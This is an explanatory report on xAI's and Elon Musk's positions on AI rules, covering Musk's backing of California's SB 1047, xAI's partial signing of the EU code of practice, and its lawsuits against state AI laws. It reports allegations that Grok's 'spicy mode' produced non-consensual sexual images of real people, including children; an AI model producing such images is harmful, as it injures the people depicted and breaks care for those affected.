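# xAI and Elon Musk on AI legislation and codes of practice

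## Who speaks for xAI, and what kinds of AI rule are in question?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023. It develops Grok, a family of language, image and video models that the public reaches mainly through a chatbot and through the social network X. Since February 2026 the company has belonged to SpaceX, the rocket maker that Musk also founded and runs. Musk has long warned that AI could be dangerous, and in August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks. xAI later signed one chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and it has sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over state AI laws. Any reading of these acts has to start with who acted and what kind of rule was at stake.

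### The company and its names

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X. In March 2025 xAI acquired X's owner, X Corp., for $33 billion in stock. "xAI and X's futures are intertwined," Musk said at the time (Fortune, 2026). On February 2, 2026, he announced that SpaceX was acquiring xAI. Tamsut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* that the deal was meant to help build data centers in space. The AI business changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceXSI in October.

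| Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| xAI | The developer of Grok, under its original trade name |
| X.AI LLC | The legal entity that brought the Colorado and Minnesota lawsuits for xAI |
| X Corp. | The company behind the social network X; a subsidiary of xAI since March 2025 |
| SpaceXAI, later SpaceXSI | xAI's trade names inside SpaceX since July 2026 |

Only X Corp. is a different business, and news reports often confuse it with the others. In 2025 X Corp. challenged a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, and in 2026 X.AI LLC challenged another Minnesota law, on fake nude images. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) attributes both suits to "Musk's company". The first suit is evidence of a social network's view of rules for platforms, and the second of an AI developer's view of rules for its own product. Virginia and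 Oregon sued the parent company, SpaceX, over Grok's images in November 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (2026).

Besides Musk, xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, can speak for the company. He came from SpaceX's satellite internet business and has been president since April 2026. But all 11 researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026, and Musk runs the parent company, so xAI would probably not publicly contradict him on regulation.

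### Five kinds of evidence for a position

A personal post by Musk is good evidence of what he was willing to say that day, but it doesn't commit anyone else. On October 4, 2026, a user on X asked about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and Musk replied, "Yes, we will make that change." Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) noted that the company's account still carried the old name and that the company had not immediately commented. Within ten days, the new name was on its account and website. So a post can be a reliable sign of what the company will do next, at least where Musk alone decides. Musk also stated his support for SB 1047 in a post, and we can only infer xAI's position from it. His interviews are the same kind of evidence.

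A statement issued in xAI's own name is better evidence of official policy, but it doesn't show that the product follows that policy. In January 2026, after a global backlash over sexualized images of women and children, xAI said that it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and had put technical blocks in place. The Virginia and Oregon suits allege that Grok's "spicy mode" produced sexual images of real people, including children, without consent. Neither those allegations nor the claim that the blocks work has been proven.

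In July 2025 xAI agreed to the safety and security chapter of the EU code but left the other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, unsigned. This is firm evidence that xAI could accept the duties in that chapter. It is not much evidence that the company would welcome the same duties as binding law elsewhere, because the code gives signatories a convenient way to show that they comply with an EU law that applies to them whether or not they sign. Signing also doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises.

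Federal disclosure reports in the United States list the topics and bills on which a company paid lobbyists and how much it spent, but the company need not report which side it took. When a company writes to a legislative committee, the letter does state its side. Companies also lobby through trade associations whose members disagree among themselves. If a company has published nothing on a bill, it may be indifferent, quietly opposed or quietly supportive.

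A lawsuit is expensive and deliberate, so it is strong evidence that a company wants to be free of a particular law, but weaker evidence of why. Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original. Each violation can cost $500,000. According to ABC News, xAI does not contest the state's interest in stopping the distribution of such images without consent. It argues that the law is too broad because it covers images to which the person depicted agreed and body parts that people routinely show in public, and does not protect companies that try in good faith to prevent abuse. Reading the suit as a defense of fake nudes therefore goes beyond what xAI filed, though its concession may not reflect its motives, since lawyers readily concede points they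 do not need to win.

The same difficulty arises in California, where xAI is fighting a law on training data. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief against xAI, told Transformer for its article *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that "you could plausibly say" the company wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all. He then attributed the broad scope of xAI's brief to the doctrinal nature of the argument. A constitutional claim has to fit the categories that courts recognize, whatever the client's motive, so the brief's scope doesn't prove what xAI wants, and neither does an opponent's interpretation.

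### What the rules ask of a developer

Frontier safety laws address catastrophic risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing these risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

A transparency law requires a developer to publish or report information without dictating how it builds its models. California's AB 2013, which xAI is challenging, is a clear example. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available in the state to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls it "modest on its face". Transparency laws and safety laws overlap. The safety laws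 SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all work largely through disclosure, which is why Transformer lists them among the laws that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger.

Anti-discrimination laws concern how an AI system affects people when it helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The term means unlawful unequal treatment or effects caused by an automated system. Colorado repealed and replaced the law on May 14, 2026, and LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the new compliance deadline. Minnesota's law on fake nudes belongs to none of these groups because it bans a function outright.

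Voluntary codes bind only those who sign them. The main example is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, though developers that don't sign it must still obey the AI Act that underlies it. The United States has used a looser form of voluntary oversight. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking AI companies to let the government examine unreleased models.

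Under federal preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law in the United States. Congress can therefore displace state AI laws by passing national rules, or it can impose a moratorium, which bars states from making or enforcing their own rules for a fixed number of years. A president cannot override a state statute by order alone, and a federal agency can do so only within powers Congress has given it. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described a July 2026 federal proposal that singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

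Preemption and a First Amendment lawsuit can both remove a state law. After preemption, Congress can still write the rule itself, but if a court holds that the First Amendment bars the government from requiring a certain disclosure, Congress cannot require it either. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the brief against xAI, told Transformer that if California loses the case, the ruling could close off an approach that members of Congress, as well as the states, want to use.

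### Training compute as a threshold

Most frontier safety laws determine which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

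Engineers commonly estimate the figure from the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations. If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about a month.

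A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate training compute before training begins, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Compute also rises roughly with capability, and training runs above the threshold are so expensive that the rules spare universities and small firms. But compute is a proxy for capability, and a fixed threshold fits less well each year because better methods extract more capability from the same number of operations and developers can train a model cheaply on the outputs of a stronger one. AB 2013 and the Colorado law have no compute threshold. They apply based on where a company offers a system or what its customers use it for, so they cover many firms that will never train a frontier model.

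### How a court suspends and tests a law

A challenge to a state law can take years, so the challenger may ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends enforcement while the lawsuit proceeds. Judges weigh how likely the challenger is to win and whether, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair. They also compare that harm with the harm an injunction would do to the other side, and consider the public interest.

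The Minnesota case shows that early rulings can depend on matters other than the Constitution. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, and asked for an injunction two days later, with the law due to take effect on August 1. The docket in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that the district court denied a temporary restraining order, a short emergency version of an injunction, on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4. The judge's main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed. The judge also found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. None of these orders is a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

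When a court does reach that question, much depends on how strictly it tests the law, and courts use three levels of scrutiny. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it.

| Level of scrutiny | What has to be true for the law to stand | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law has a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim | Ordinary economic regulation; courts apply a similarly lenient test to many required disclosures of plain facts about a product |
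| Intermediate | The state shows a substantial aim, and shows that the law directly advances it without burdening much more speech than it needs to | Many rules on advertising and other commercial speech |
| Strict | The state shows a compelling aim, and shows that no less restrictive law would achieve it | Laws that single out speech for its content or viewpoint |

Courts strike down most laws under strict scrutiny and uphold most under the rational basis test, so the level of scrutiny often decides the case. Transformer reports that in the dispute over AB 2013, xAI argues for strict scrutiny and California for rational basis, while the trial court applied intermediate scrutiny. The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California and other western states. Courts in New York and Illinois could follow its reasoning when reviewing their own states' laws but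 would not have to.

### Timeline

- August 26, 2024: Musk posts in support of SB 1047.
- September 28, 2024: Newsom signs AB 2013.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- March 28, 2025: Musk announces that xAI has acquired X Corp.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- July 10, 2025: The European Commission publishes the code of practice.
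- July 31, 2025: xAI says it will sign the code's safety and security chapter.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
- December 29, 2025: xAI sues California over AB 2013.
- February 2, 2026: SpaceX acquires xAI.
- Early 2026: A federal court refuses to suspend AB 2013.
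- April 9, 2026: xAI sues Colorado over SB 24-205.
- April 24, 2026: The US government joins the Colorado case on xAI's side.
- April 27, 2026: The court suspends enforcement in Colorado at the parties' request.
- May 14, 2026: Colorado repeals and replaces SB 24-205.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order on voluntary oversight of unreleased models.
- July 2026: xAI takes the name SpaceXAI.
- July 23, 2026: The Economist publishes an interview in which Musk proposes that rival labs review each other's models.
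- July 27, 2026: xAI sues Minnesota over its ban on AI-generated fake nudes.
- September 4, 2026: A federal judge refuses to suspend the Minnesota law.
- September 29, 2026: Musk attends a White House meeting on AI innovation and oversight.
- October 2, 2026: The Eighth Circuit puts the Minnesota law on hold.
- October 4, 2026: Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
- November 2026: Virginia and Oregon sue SpaceX over sexual images made with Grok.

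## Why did Musk back SB 1047?

Musk most likely backed SB 1047 because he had wanted governments to regulate AI for years and had little to lose by posting in the bill's favor. He was also suing OpenAI, which opposed the bill, but rivalry explains the endorsement less well because xAI would have had to follow the same rules. How much weight each motive deserves depends on what the bill would have required of xAI.

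### What the final bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on additional data. The limits for fine-tuning were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and the company that did it took on a developer's duties. From 2027, a state agency would set the compute limits, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The dollar limits would change only with inflation.

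Legislators wrote SB 1047 for models that did not yet exist. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June 2024 staff analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, put the bill's threshold at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model.

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct would be a crime for a person. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

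| Stage | What a developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Protect the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut it down promptly; adopt a written safety and security protocol and publish it, with redactions |
| Before release | Assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm; keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests; take reasonable care to put safeguards in place |
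| Every year | Review the protocol; send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a top executive; from 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted audit report |
| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. A full shutdown meant stopping the training run, the model and any copies or modified versions that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify, had complained about the shutdown rule, and the committee narrowed it in June.

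SB 1047 would have gone further than a transparency law by barring developers from releasing any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

Under the bill, a developer also could not prevent employees from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner that it was breaking the rules, or punish them for doing so. The same protection applied to warnings that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to fall under the rest of the bill. Unpaid advisers who worked on these risks counted as employees, as did contractors.

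The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. Those penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, such as a missed audit that harmed nobody, the attorney general could still ask for a court order. The bill also allowed claims for damages, including punitive damages.

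### Would it have covered xAI?

Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, noted that xAI had just opened a new computing cluster in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said that summer that it had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory, but large training runs achieve only part of that. At 35 percent utilization, the whole cluster would reach the bill's compute limit in about a month:

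100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or about 33 days

If renting one chip cost $2 an hour, the run would also pass the cost limit:

100,000 chips × 33 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $158 million

The rental price and the utilization rate are assumptions, but the result doesn't depend much on either. At 50 percent utilization, the run would take 23 days and cost about $111 million, still above the limit. At 35 percent, the bill would not have covered the run only if the market price were below about $1.26 per chip-hour. The bill used market prices, so owning its chips would not have helped xAI avoid coverage. The definition of a developer didn't depend on where a company had its headquarters, so moving out of California would not by itself have exempted xAI.

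The maximum penalty on a $158 million training run would have been about $16 million for a first violation and $47 million for a later one. A company that could afford such a run would have faced larger financial risks from damages after a disaster and from a court order keeping a model off the market.

### Musk's post and xAI's silence

On August 26, 2024, Musk wrote on X, "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," but concluded that California "should probably pass" the bill. He added that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, and compared it to the rules for other products and technologies that could endanger people, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*. Business Insider reported that he also called his support a "bitter pill" and said he was only being consistent. He noted that xAI's team worked mainly in Palo Alto,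 so he evidently knew the bill would affect his own company.

The legislative session ended that week. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. Musk's support probably did not decide either vote. The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 to 1 and passed the final one by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. Musk's post may have mattered more in the public argument, because it made the bill harder to portray as Democrats crushing progress. Silicon Valley opponents had tried to portray it that way, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published an account of the campaign from the supporters' side.

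xAI itself appears never to have taken a formal position. The Assembly committee's June analysis lists about 40 registered supporters and 20 opponents, and xAI is in neither group. Its absence in June proves little, because OpenAI and Meta were missing as well, and both wrote letters against the bill. Astral Codex Ten counts xAI among the supporters but cites no letter or filing. Many people in the debate seem simply to have assumed that the company agreed with Musk.

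### How other companies lined up

OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill in a letter to Wiener five days before Musk's post. It argued that frontier models raise national security questions, which federal agencies are better equipped to handle than California's attorney general. It wanted states to keep to narrower problems, such as biased hiring software and deepfakes. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

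Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", as Local News Matters (2024) reported, and Google wrote a similar letter. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it gives its models away for others to modify. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz raised the same concern on behalf of startups that build on free models. According to Quach (2024), in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, the firm and its allies argued that companies would stop publishing models if they might face criminal charges for what strangers did with altered versions. The final text partly addressed this objection by letting the attorney general bring civil lawsuits rather than prosecutions. But developers still had to take reasonable care over some versions they no longer controlled.

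Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, by contrast grew more supportive of the bill after Wiener adopted several of the company's amendments, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk therefore endorsed a bill that another leading developer had already helped to soften.

### The link through Dan Hendrycks

Musk also had a personal connection to the bill's backers. Dan Hendrycks, a computer scientist who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has advised Musk on safety since xAI's founding in 2023. The center's advocacy arm was one of SB 1047's three co-sponsors, the outside groups that formally promote a bill in California. Hendrycks played "a big role" in drafting the bill, according to *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024).

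xAI paid Hendrycks a dollar a year and gave him no equity, so he had little to gain financially from helping the company. Critics instead attacked his stake in Gray Swan AI, a startup that develops tools for auditing AI risks, because the bill would have created demand for audits. He replied that he would give up the stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

There is little evidence that Hendrycks persuaded Musk, or that xAI helped write its own regulation. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Musk's endorsement. When Hendrycks discussed the bill with Quach, he spoke for the center and not for xAI. Still, Musk is unlikely to have misunderstood what he was endorsing, since one of his own advisers knew the text as well as almost anyone.

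### Conviction, rivalry or a cheap gesture

Musk's record from before xAI existed is the best evidence that he meant what he wrote. In July 2017, almost six years before he founded the company, he urged a meeting of American governors to regulate AI before it did serious harm. He had also given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a group that is concerned with catastrophic risks and supported SB 1047. Even Wiener, who told KQED that he and Musk were not fans of each other, called the endorsement "very consistent with his long history".

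Musk backed SB 1047 even though he was supporting Donald Trump for president and the bill's author was a Democrat. Quach reported that the bill's backers were acting partly from fear that Trump would undo federal work on AI safety.

Still, a general belief in regulation doesn't explain why Musk chose this bill or why he waited six months to endorse it. His post didn't defend any particular provision. If conviction were the whole explanation, we would expect him to have also supported SB 53, the milder bill that followed, but neither he nor xAI publicly backed it.

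Rivalry with OpenAI may explain Musk's support for SB 1047. He co-founded the company in 2015, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and by August 2024 had sued it twice. The bill's whistleblower rules dealt with a sensitive issue for OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Hetzner that nearly half of the company's AI governance staff had left. He had given up his shares in OpenAI rather than sign an agreement not to talk about the company. SB 1047 would have barred developers from using such agreements to stop employees from warning the attorney general.

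But the bill could help xAI compete only if it hurt rivals more than it hurt xAI, and the text gives little reason to expect that. The same thresholds applied to everyone. Writing a protocol and hiring an auditor cost about the same for a large company as for a small one, so the burden would have been relatively heavier on xAI than on Google or Meta. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could also consider whether its protocol was worse than those of comparable developers. That would favor companies with established safety teams over xAI, which was little more than a year old. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers. If it was right, the bill would have put xAI at a disadvantage.

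Musk may have expected the bill to fail. In June many of the people Quach spoke to doubted that it would become law, and Newsom had already warned against overregulating AI. Several of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto it. Musk could therefore take credit for supporting safety without much risk that xAI would have to comply. Even if the bill had become law, audits and penalties for harm would not have begun until 2026. He still hedged his support with "probably", and xAI seems to have put nothing on record that it might later have had to defend.

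Supporting the bill did carry some risk for Musk, however. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both had registered lobbyists working on the bill, which suggests they thought it could become law. If Newsom had signed it, a month of training on the Memphis cluster could have made xAI subject to it. Musk also sided against investors and executives whose goodwill was useful to him, and he predicted that some of them would be upset. He took a small but real risk of binding his own company, and conviction explains that better than rivalry does. The low stakes help explain why he supported the bill with a post rather than a campaign.

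### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the state Senate (Newsom, 2024), he objected first to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the bill would not have covered them. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but a model that cost less than $100 million to train would still not have been covered unless the Legislature changed the law.

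He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This is a reasonable objection to a law about everyday harms, but it is weaker against SB 1047, which was written out of concern that someone might turn a general-purpose model into a weapon, whatever its developer had intended. A rule for high-risk uses does little to stop terrorists, because they will not register what they are doing.

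Newsom also objected that the bill was not based on an analysis of the evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. This put him at odds with OpenAI, which had argued mainly that the federal government should regulate frontier models.

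Supporters of SB 1047 doubted that Newsom had given his real reasons for vetoing it. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that hardly anyone in the debate had asked for stricter rules on small models, and that Newsom had objected to the bill for regulating too little, yet his veto left nothing regulated. It suggested that wealthy technology donors had swayed him, but relied on anonymous sources and offered no direct proof. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener responded that voluntary commitments from AI companies "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". The next year he introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed after the Legislature dropped the requirement for outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*.

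## What did xAI sign in the EU code, and what did it refuse?

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which is by far the longest of the three. Refusing the chapters on transparency and copyright removed none of its legal duties, because those come from the EU AI Act, which applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters.

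### What the AI Act requires

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Since August 2, 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has given the provider of such a model four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and hand this over if the AI Office asks. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
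- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the owner has opted out. On the web, an owner can opt out through robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting such opt-outs.

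Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute has two weeks to notify the Commission, though it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

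### What a signature changes

A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate for this purpose. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

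A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that the company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the gaps. They also warn that the company may receive more requests for information.

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counted 40 measures in the final code, with three in the transparency chapter, five in the copyright chapter and 32 in the safety and security chapter. xAI accepted the safety and security measures, which make up four-fifths of the total. But one copyright measure that limits what a crawler may collect could matter more to a developer than several measures about internal procedure.

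The transparency chapter is mostly about record-keeping. Signatories record details such as the model's size, design, training process and energy use on a standard form, which they keep for ten years. They give some of this information to companies that build on the model and the rest to the AI Office on request. The chapter encourages them to publish the information but doesn't require it.

### The safety and security chapter

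Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments:

1. Adopt a written safety and security framework, apply it and keep it up to date.
2. Identify the systemic risks that a model could pose.
3. Analyze each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead.
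5. Put safety measures in place, such as filters or a gradual release.
6. Protect the model against theft and unauthorized access.
7. Report to the AI Office on each model.
8. Make particular people responsible for the risks and give them enough resources.
9. Track serious incidents and report them.
10. Keep records, and publish summaries where outsiders need them to manage the risks.

Every signatory has to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other systemic risks that its model might pose.

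In the framework, the company defines tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards for each tier. It also estimates when its models will reach tiers they have not yet reached. For each new model, it compares the test results with the tiers, adding a safety margin because tests can miss things. If the risks are unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced them, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reads the chapter as requiring the company to explain in the framework how it will carry out commitments 2 to 6.

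In the model report, the company explains why it considers a particular model safe enough to release. The report contains the evaluation results, a description of the safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The company should send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one. For its most capable models, the company updates the report at least every six months. The public may see only a summary.

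Signatories must also bring in qualified, independent evaluators to test a model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar model that has already gone through the process, or the company searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, but the company has to show that it searched, for example with a public call open for 20 business days.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved:

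| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

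Much of this resembles SB 1047, but that bill set a legal standard of unreasonable risk that a California court could have applied. The chapter makes heavy demands about process but lets each company define acceptable risk for itself, which leaves xAI considerable freedom over the result. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the AI Office is therefore enforcing rules whose key terms depend partly on the developers' own criteria.

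### xAI's statement and the other developers

xAI announced its decision on X on July 31, 2025. It said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign the safety and security chapter, but that other parts of the AI Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported for Reuters. It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

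xAI directed the first objection at the Act as well as the code, but it did not identify the requirements that it thought would harm innovation or explain how they would do so. If it meant the transparency chapter, the complaint is hard to credit, because that chapter mainly tells companies how to write down information that Article 53 already requires them to keep. A worry about trade secrets would be more plausible, but xAI did not mention one.

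The European Commission currently lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most of xAI's main Western rivals therefore accepted the chapters that it refused. xAI is listed separately, as the only company that signed just one chapter. An earlier version of the list had 28 full signatories. Eight small organizations have since disappeared from it and one company, AI Studio Delta, has joined, but no major developer has left and xAI's entry is unchanged.

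Google warned that the Act could have unintended consequences when it announced that it would sign the code, but it signed all three chapters. Meta signed none of them, and Shah reported its view that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI had a similar complaint about copyright. Because Meta also declined the safety chapter, it has to prove by other means that it meets all the duties in Articles 53 and 55, while xAI has to do so only for Article 53.

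### Grok 4.5, duty by duty

xAI put Grok 4.5 on the EU market on July 14, 2026, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the duties, but Grok 4.5 came too late for that extension.

It almost certainly counts as a model with systemic risk. xAI has not published its training compute, but it reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the company describes the model family as "1.5T-scale", which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. If the model uses all of them for every token, the usual formula gives:

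6 × 1.5 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is nine times the EU threshold. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. Grok 4.5 would still pass the threshold if it used about 170 billion parameters per token, a ninth of its total. The estimate leaves out images, audio, video and later stages of training, all of which would raise it.

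| Duty | Does xAI's signature help to prove compliance? | What xAI has published for Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | No full documentation, and the Act does not require it to publish any |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | A model card with intended uses and test results |
| Copyright policy | No | A few sentences in the training summary |
| Public training summary | No | A summary dated July 8, 2026, with an update on August 12 |
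| Model evaluation | Yes | Tests of hacking, biology, chemistry and resistance to misuse |
| Risk assessment and reduction | Yes | A description of safeguards |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Nothing; reports go to the authorities |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Nothing on how it protects the model from theft |

For the technical documentation, xAI could use its own format or fill in the Commission's form, which anyone can download. xAI must give more than marketing material to the companies that build on Grok 4.5, such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It also needs a written copyright policy and evidence that it follows the policy, such as its crawler's settings. None of this has to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether xAI has done it.

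In its public training summary, xAI reports that it used public datasets, licensed works, private data from other companies, pages collected by its own crawler, conversations with users, and text and images generated by AI. It ticked the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. That band has no upper limit, and Maynard found in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that a small open model with three billion parameters falls into the same band for text. The template calls for the most relevant domain names, but xAI listed only types of site, such as research repositories and patent databases.

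This answer gives little detail, but other developers did no better. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an audit by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between a C-minus and a D for usefulness. The lab criticized xAI in particular for not mentioning the removal of child sexual abuse material. xAI describes general filters for illegal content, including keyword rules and automated classifiers, but doesn't mention that category.

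xAI also ticked "No" in answer to whether it had signed a code that includes commitments on copyright opt-outs. Maynard took this to mean that xAI had not signed the code at all. The answer is correct for the copyright chapter, which contains those commitments, and doesn't contradict the signature on the safety chapter.

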